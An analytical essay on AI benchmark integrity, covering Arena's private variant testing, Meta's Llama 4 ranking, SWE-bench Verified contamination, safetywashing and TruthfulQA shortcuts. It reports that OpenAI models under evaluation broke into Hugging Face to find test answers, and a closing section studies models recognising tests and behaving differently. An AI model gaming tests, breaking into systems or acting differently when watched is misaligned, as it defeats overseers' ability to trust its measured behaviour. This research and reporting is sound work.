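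Researchers also merge models for purposes unrelated to a general ranking. Hitit and colleagues cite work that uses merging to give one model several specialised skills, to keep a model from forgetting old knowledge as it learns, to build a strong teacher for training smaller models, and to make models harder to trick into unsafe answers. An organisation with dozens of fine-tuned models could save a great deal by combining them. For these uses, a merged model that keeps the abilities of two others is a success even if it sets no record.

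When the newsletter SemiAnalysis criticised Hugging Face's influence on open-source AI, Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* replied that the company was not misleading developers and that open models were making real progress. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the article, had helped create the leaderboard. In a later review of about 7,400 models, Hugging Face found that smaller and smaller models were reaching the scores of much larger ones. Contamination, which was especially common among high-scoring 7B models, surely explains some of that trend, but the GSM1k results make it unlikely that it explains all of it.

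The leaderboard also left behind what Kearns calls almost certainly the biggest public database of language model results. Kearns used 4,395 models from the leaderboard's second version to look for common factors behind their scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The strongest factor appeared to be mainly model size. Size would probably have mattered less if contamination had determined most of the scores.

### Retirement in March 2025

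Hugging Face stopped accepting submissions on 13 March 2025, when the second version had results for 4,576 models. Kearns reports that the maintainers said the board was becoming obsolete. Developers were now trying to improve models' ability to reason at length and to act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and none of the six tests measured these abilities. The maintainers did not give contamination or merging as the reason.

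The next day burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the board was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialised leaderboards run by other groups, starting with Chatbot Arena. Sharing the work seemed more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model.

One user, who said their model had been the best of those based on Mistral 7B, strongly disagreed. They complained that the recommended boards ranked only models from large providers, which had prepared heavily for the tests, and that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their work. They wanted Hugging Face to keep the board open to everyone and replace the tests every few months. That would have given contamination less time to spread, but Hugging Face would have had to rerun thousands of models after every change or leave old and new models without comparable scores.

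## Companies competing for rank: Chatbot Arena and coding benchmarks

Chatbot Arena was the first replacement that Hugging Face recommended for its own leaderboard. Visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so there is no answer key to leak into a model's training data. But the largest AI companies care a great deal about their rank there, and critics soon accused some of them of gaming it. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

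### How votes become ratings

Arena calls each comparison between two unnamed models a battle, and a visitor can vote for either answer or declare a tie. The site can't simply count wins, because a model that had met mostly weak opponents would look too strong. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank athletes and video game players. The method gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

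$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Software then searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. If model A has a strength of 3, B of 2 and C of 1, A should beat B in $3/(3+2) = 60\%$ of their battles, and B should beat C in 67%. A should beat C in 75%, which the method can predict even if A and C have never been compared directly.

Arena reports the strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A's odds against B are three to two, so its lead is $400 \log_{10} 1.5$, or about 70 points. A model with a lead of 10 points wins only 51.4% of battles, so two models several places apart can be almost equally popular.

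### Who tested in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed case that the competition was unfair. It combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that builds language models, and some had entered models in Arena themselves. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than its rivals' closed models. They disclose all this. Their work at Cohere gives them a stake in the result, but it also gave them evidence that outsiders lacked, such as the prompts Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

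Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues counted these models by scraping about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recording the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from university laboratories. Meta tested all 27 in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could look at the scores of all its variants, publish the highest and withdraw the other variants.

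Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects both claims, saying that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, posted the rules on its blog that month. They do allow anonymous testing, provide for sharing the results privately and let a developer withdraw a model. The policy therefore wasn't secret, but LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had left this unclear. Cohere did not learn that other developers were doing this until it complained about its own treatment in late 2024.

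LMArena also points out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is only weak evidence that access had always been equal, because Cohere had never tested privately before then and at least four of its entries were part of the study.

### What choosing the best variant is worth

Those entries were an experiment. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good release candidates in Cohere's own tests.

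| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 | 1052 | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 | 1059 | 9 |

LMArena correctly replies that the gap between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But noise is enough to support the critics' argument, because a developer can gain four places without improving its model by publishing the higher-scoring copy and withdrawing the other.

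LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points to a company's rating by luck, and that the advantage fades as new visitors vote. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Between evenly matched models, a win rate measured from 3,000 votes has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6. The highest rating among 50 equally good variants should be a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

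This covers only variants that are equally good. Singh and colleagues also simulated developers choosing among variants of differing strength, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the original plot of this simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, which determined the size of the gain. The objection is fair, because Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, and nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much they differed.

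The two versions of the larger model are more informative, because the 38-point gap between them is hard to attribute to luck. Visitors probably did prefer one of them. New votes would not remove that advantage, and LMArena doesn't think they should, arguing that a good benchmark ought to help developers find their best model. It is doubtful that the winning version was better in any other respect, since each version had done slightly better on different benchmarks. The disagreement is therefore less about statistics than about whether Arena's voters reward the right things.

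### Learning what visitors ask

Private testing also gives a company data. Developers who connect their models to Arena through their own servers receive every prompt that visitors send to those models. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%.

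LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues count Llama and Gemma separately as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model but not everything that went into making it. They attribute another 29.7% of the data to open-weight models, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

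They also found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way. According to Arena's later rules, the software reweights the votes so that uneven exposure doesn't bias the ratings. Even with reweighting, the companies whose models appear most often collect the most prompts.

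These prompts are useful partly because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on the same amount of material, varying only how much came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between each copy's answers and those of a small Llama model. They also ran MMLU to check for broader improvement.

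| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On Arena's own scale, the same increase against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points. But LMArena objects that ArenaHard, unlike Arena, uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from models built in many different ways, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts, which could learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

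The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps with the kind of questions asked on Arena. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is limited to them, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on it.

### Models that stop competing

Finally, Singh and colleagues criticize how Arena retires models. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones, a modest difference.

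Retiring models can distort the ranking because the Bradley-Terry method assumes that the contest stays the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we can guess that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but not who would win at tennis. Arena's mix of prompts has changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that was retired early would have a rating based mostly on English prompts, and this would also distort the ratings of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

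The simulation shows that this can happen but does not measure how much it has changed the real ranking. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the point and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025. Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena, and Meta highlighted this in its press release, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports. But the model in second place was an "experimental chat version", different from the one the public could download.

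LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge them. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters, and announced that it would change its own rules. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

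LMArena has an optional "style control" ranking, meant to remove the effect of length and formatting. It moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions. Either the customisation appealed to voters in ways that style control doesn't measure, or the experimental model gave better answers than the one Meta released. The 32nd place also calls for some caution, because many of the models above it had nearly the same score.

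Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the new models' uneven quality on services that had not finished setting them up. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. LeCun had played almost no part in Llama since its first version and left Meta on poor terms with its new AI leadership, but his account matches what LMArena had already found.

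Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) requires a developer that publishes a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses what Meta did, but a company can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases that same model to everyone.

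### Arena as a business

Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. That September it started selling detailed evaluations, based on its visitors' votes and conversations, to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. By June 2026 its annualised revenue was $100 million, more than three times December's figure. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

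Arena used the occasion to launch a ranking for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that the ranking examines whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena said the world needed a neutral third party for such tests. Its published rules don't tie a model's rank to payment. But Arena makes its money from the laboratories it ranks, so it has a reason to keep them content, and readers have to trust that this doesn't affect its decisions.

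Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in late October 2026, which meet some of the critics' demands. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, publishes its ranking software and usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in a battle. Developers can't stop a test of a public model once it has started. If a model was first tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new people have voted. LMArena originally promised this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once. The rule now covers more cases but no longer specifies a number of votes.

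Arena did not accept the two demands that would have hurt large companies most. It sets no fixed limit on how many private variants a developer can test, and developers still receive the results privately and can withdraw a model before its rating settles.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Companies also compete on programming tests, where software can check the answers and voters' taste doesn't matter. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report or request, along with the project's code as it was at the time, and has to change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, all of which it has to pass. Some check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

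Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score and advised others to stop too.

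The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

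The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI examined, and it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. OpenAI chose tasks that gave o3 trouble, where flaws were most likely to turn up. Still, 16% is enough to make the top of the ranking unreliable. If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Models sometimes passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned about later versions of the software during training. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month gain, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

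To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models over as many as 15 turns per task and try to draw out memorized material. All three, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions in exact detail. Claude also reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 was given the answers, OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not given too much away.

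This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also says that better scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in programming, but its audit doesn't establish that because it doesn't estimate how many points came from memory. OpenAI was assessing a benchmark on which its own models compete, although it had created this version and presented its own model as the first example of contamination. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

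### The same test under different conditions

Two companies' scores on the same programming benchmark may not be comparable if the companies use different scaffolds, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. A better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, labels the benchmark "flawed" and warns that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Epoch AI's scores from before and after the upgrade may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

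Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could confirm work on its computers. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80.0%. On the 484 tasks, the same model would score 82.6% if it had failed all 16 of the missing tasks, and 79.3% if it had solved them all. Leaving out tasks, even with no cheating involved, could therefore move the score by more than half of the whole industry's gain over six months.

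Scoring rules also affect results. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to multiple-choice questions, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50.

Companies that launched models in September 2026 published coding scores from different setups, which made the scores hard to compare. A two-point lead could have come from a better model, a better scaffold or a different selection of tasks. Having a single evaluator run every model, as Hugging Face did, makes the comparison fairer, but a single scaffold may still suit one company's models better than another's. Hugging Face's mathematics checker had a similar flaw, as it gave higher scores to models that copied a particular phrase.

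### Limits, records and hidden tests

Singh and colleagues suggest that Arena let each developer test at most three private variants at a time. With 3,000 votes per model, luck would then add about 5 points to the best of three equally good variants, instead of about 13 to the best of 27. Arena prefers to collect fresh votes, which corrects for luck better than a limit does, provided Arena discards the old votes. If it counts 3,000 old votes alongside 3,000 new ones, half of the gain from luck remains. But fresh votes don't remove the advantage a company gets from learning, through its other 26 variants, what Arena's visitors like. A limit reduces that advantage as well as the effect of luck, though it also restricts developers who have honest reasons for comparing many versions before a release.

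They consider it more important that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. Outsiders could then see how many attempts lay behind a score. Readers who knew that a model was the best of 27 could discount its lead, and the developer could not hide the other 26 results. ImageNet's organisers could show what Baidu had done in 2015 because they had records of the submissions. For a programming benchmark, the record should also include the scaffold, the list of tasks and the model's complete output, so that others could repeat the run or find correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Companies would resist some of this, since private results can reveal their plans and full outputs can help competitors copy a model.

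An audit trail can't show whether a model memorised the answers before the test began. To prevent memorisation, OpenAI wants more tests that experts write privately and never post online. Its example is GDPval, for which specialists write the tasks and trained people, rather than a rigid answer checker, grade the responses. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources.

Keeping the questions secret is also difficult. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, and the company could keep them, as developers on Arena already do with visitors' prompts. Keeping the answers off the public web is not enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face to look for a test's answers.

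The main objection to hidden tests is that people have to trust whoever owns them. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks and the tests, and any rival could have checked its findings. If a private benchmark had the same faults, only its owner could find them, and an owner that builds models or sells services to companies that do might be slow to disclose them. Similarly, Arena's critics could count Meta's private variants but never learned their scores.

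A benchmark's owner can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the tasks in confidence, and by publishing each set of questions after retiring it. Outsiders could then check old rankings, though not the current one. That limit seems acceptable for programming tests, where memorised answers have already done so much damage. Arena withholds private scores rather than questions, and the only drawback to publishing those scores would be losing the goodwill of its largest customers.

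## Should safety research compete on benchmarks?

Competition for rank has drawn much effort towards chat and programming, and some safety researchers would like to direct the same effort at preventing harm. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), building benchmarks is already the most common response to the documented harms and risks of AI, and continues a long-standing habit in computer science.

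### Using metrics to attract researchers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argue for benchmarks in the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, which they drafted in 2022. "Metrics drive the ML field," they write, so anyone who wants more work on a neglected problem should define a good metric for it. Newcomers could then start working on the problem immediately, as they could under the common task method.

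Most of their essay is practical advice. A benchmark should have at least a few thousand test examples, so that researchers can detect an improvement of 1%. That is about right, since if two models disagree on 6% of 3,000 examples, a gap of one point is a little over two standard errors. The benchmark should need no human judges, and today's models should do badly on it, because researchers who see a score of 90% assume there is little left to do. Hendrycks and Woodside also recommend averaging all subcategories into a single number, since researchers are much more likely to adopt a benchmark that has one.

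Some of Hendrycks and Woodside's advice makes a benchmark more popular but less informative, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objection to one ranking for all users also applies to the single average. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that researchers can exploit a benchmark's peculiarities, and they rely on reviewers and the benchmark's makers to keep the work honest. Their advice makes most sense where hardly anyone would otherwise work on the problem.

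The Center for AI Safety acted on the argument with SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. It opened in March 2024 and took entries until February 2025, according to *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. Three entries won $50,000 each, and five others shared another $100,000.

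One first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests how useful and secure AI agents are under attack, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Another went to Cybench, a test of models' cybersecurity skills, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Developers competing on AgentDojo's security scores would make their agents safer, but competition on Cybench would produce models that are better at hacking. Cybench is still useful for warning of dangerous capabilities, as long as developers don't compete for the top score.

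The number of entries shows that prizes can persuade people to design safety benchmarks. The argument holds only if other researchers then compete on those benchmarks and a better score means a safer model.

### Separating safety from capability

Hendrycks also supplied the idea for a study that casts doubt on that last step. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A developer can raise the score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, then present the gain in general capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

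They began with a table $B$ of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If $w_j$ is the weight of test $j$, the capability score of model $i$ is

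$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, because a model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with every test arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. Spearman's correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties,

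$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks.

Suppose five models take two capability tests, an exam and a set of mathematics problems. If scores on the two tests rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, so each model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

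| Model | Exam | Mathematics | Capability score | Moral knowledge | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | −1.9 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.7 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.4 | 60 | 75 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.9 | 75 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.1 | 90 | 60 |

The moral knowledge ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. For jailbreak resistance, they add up to 28, so the correlation is −0.4. A developer could expect to climb the moral knowledge ranking just by training a more capable model, but would need some other method to climb the jailbreak resistance ranking.

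These are the main results for real chat models. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| What a high score is supposed to show | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
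| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Answering hard questions, for research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy test | −0.67 |
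| Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers conclude that people are bad at guessing which tests measure capability, and that benchmark designers should calculate and publish the correlation.

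How closely a safety metric tracks accuracy sometimes depends more on its formula than on its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. On MMLU, models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

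Ren and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ's makers included a set of unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported scores on the unambiguous set as a measure of safety, even though they had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

### When capability does help safety

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine, for example, is less likely to recommend a dangerous dose. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve such properties, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that ordinary scaling won't fix. They also point out that scaling gives models more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so the overall risk can rise while several safety scores improve.

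This is sensible advice about where to focus effort, but the correlation can't show whether scaling alone caused the improvement. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a truthfulness test, in order of capability, and safety training then adds 20 points to each. The correlation with capability is 1 both before and after, even though the training raised every score. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, makes a similar argument. A good score requires both knowledge and a disposition to tell the truth. If every developer trained that disposition well, most of the remaining differences between models would come from knowledge. The post adds that chat models score substantially higher than base models with similar capability scores, which suggests that the training does help.

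Researchers could avoid the problem by testing a single model before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues considered this but doubt that people would keep doing it once a benchmark became popular. Research on how image models perform on blurred or damaged pictures once had measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

The GPQA result supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ren and colleagues draw. Research on scalable oversight studies how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. A typical experiment might test whether a non-expert can get correct answers out of a stronger model, and GPQA's questions are hard enough for this. The correlation of 0.78 is a good reason not to count a model's own GPQA score as a safety result, but it doesn't make the oversight experiment capability research, because that experiment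 measures whether the non-expert ends up with correct answers.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Across that range, almost any test that requires understanding English will track capability. The correlation could be much weaker among a few leading models of similar ability, which are the ones a company would usually compare. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

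### What TruthfulQA measures

More capable models now tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, the reverse of the pattern at its release. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation in *TruthfulQA* is that larger models are better at learning to imitate human writing, including its misconceptions.

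By 2024, the correlation was 0.81. Larger models had once done worse on the same questions, but Ren and colleagues now considered the test highly liable to safetywashing. Developers had adopted new training methods in the meantime, so a correlation calculated when a benchmark comes out may not hold for the next generation of models.

Many researchers used a multiple-choice version of the test, which had a more basic flaw. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so someone who has never heard the song can rule out both. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja combined this trick with a second one, picking the odd one out. Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree using such rules could in theory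 reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. A version they built, in which a language model applied the rules, scored about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

The benchmark's creators intended models to see each answer option separately. Their software computed the probability a model gave to each one and chose the highest. Other people then began listing all the options in the prompt, which made the tricks possible. In response to Turner's analysis, the creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible.

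They also argue that models had not been using the tricks much, because nearly all of them did better with two options than with the original list. This is weak evidence, since guessing is also more likely to succeed with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and about 69% with the original list. Their stronger evidence is that the models performed very similarly on the two versions overall, so most earlier comparisons were probably sound.

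The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on pairs of answers without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the pairs. Some of that accuracy could come from real knowledge, because a model may recognise a popular myth without seeing the question.

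Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out knowledge by using only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how many negative words it contains. A simple classifier with nothing else to go on labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. On the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, the researchers report that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. That pattern is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, since the truthful reply is often "No". But it means that a developer who trained a model on similar pairs could raise its truthfulness score without making it more truthful. (Some models on Hugging Face's leaderboard had gained more directly, from training data that contained TruthfulQA's own prompts.)

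Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that did most to give the answers away. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the classifier got only 52.2% of the answers right. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the shorter test as on the full one, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. So TruthfulQA seems to resemble the inference tests in GLUE, where shortcuts also undermined the meaning of the scores more than the ranking of the models.

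### Few published safety scores

Developers can't compete on safety benchmarks unless they publish their results, and most publish very few. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, checked which results developers had reported for seven prominent models from 2025 on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible safety results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two safety results.

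The size of this gap depends partly on which tests Stanford put on its lists. The capability list is mostly tests the industry had already adopted as standards, while the safety list includes a bias test from 2021 that developers may consider out of date. Stanford HAI also cautions that companies test safety internally and hire people to attack their own models. But they seldom publish results on a common set of tests, so customers can't tell which company's model is safer, even if every company has measured its own carefully.

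Most rankings by independent evaluators cover reasoning, coding and mathematics, so they do little to fill the gap, although Arena's new alignment ranking is an exception. Stanford HAI attributes the shortage partly to the nature of the subject. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a hospital. Resistance to jailbreaks means much the same thing everywhere, yet developers still report it inconsistently. A better metric would help with fairness, but usable metrics for jailbreaks already exist, so developers may need a customer or a regulator to demand the scores.

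### Models that recognise a test

Even if safety benchmarks were well designed and every developer reported their scores, the scores would mislead if models behaved better during tests than in ordinary use. A language model can often tell a test from a real request, and it might behave differently as a result.

The most careful recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *EvalDetectBench* collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, mostly chats and coding sessions that people had made public. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

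The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the three closed families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83.

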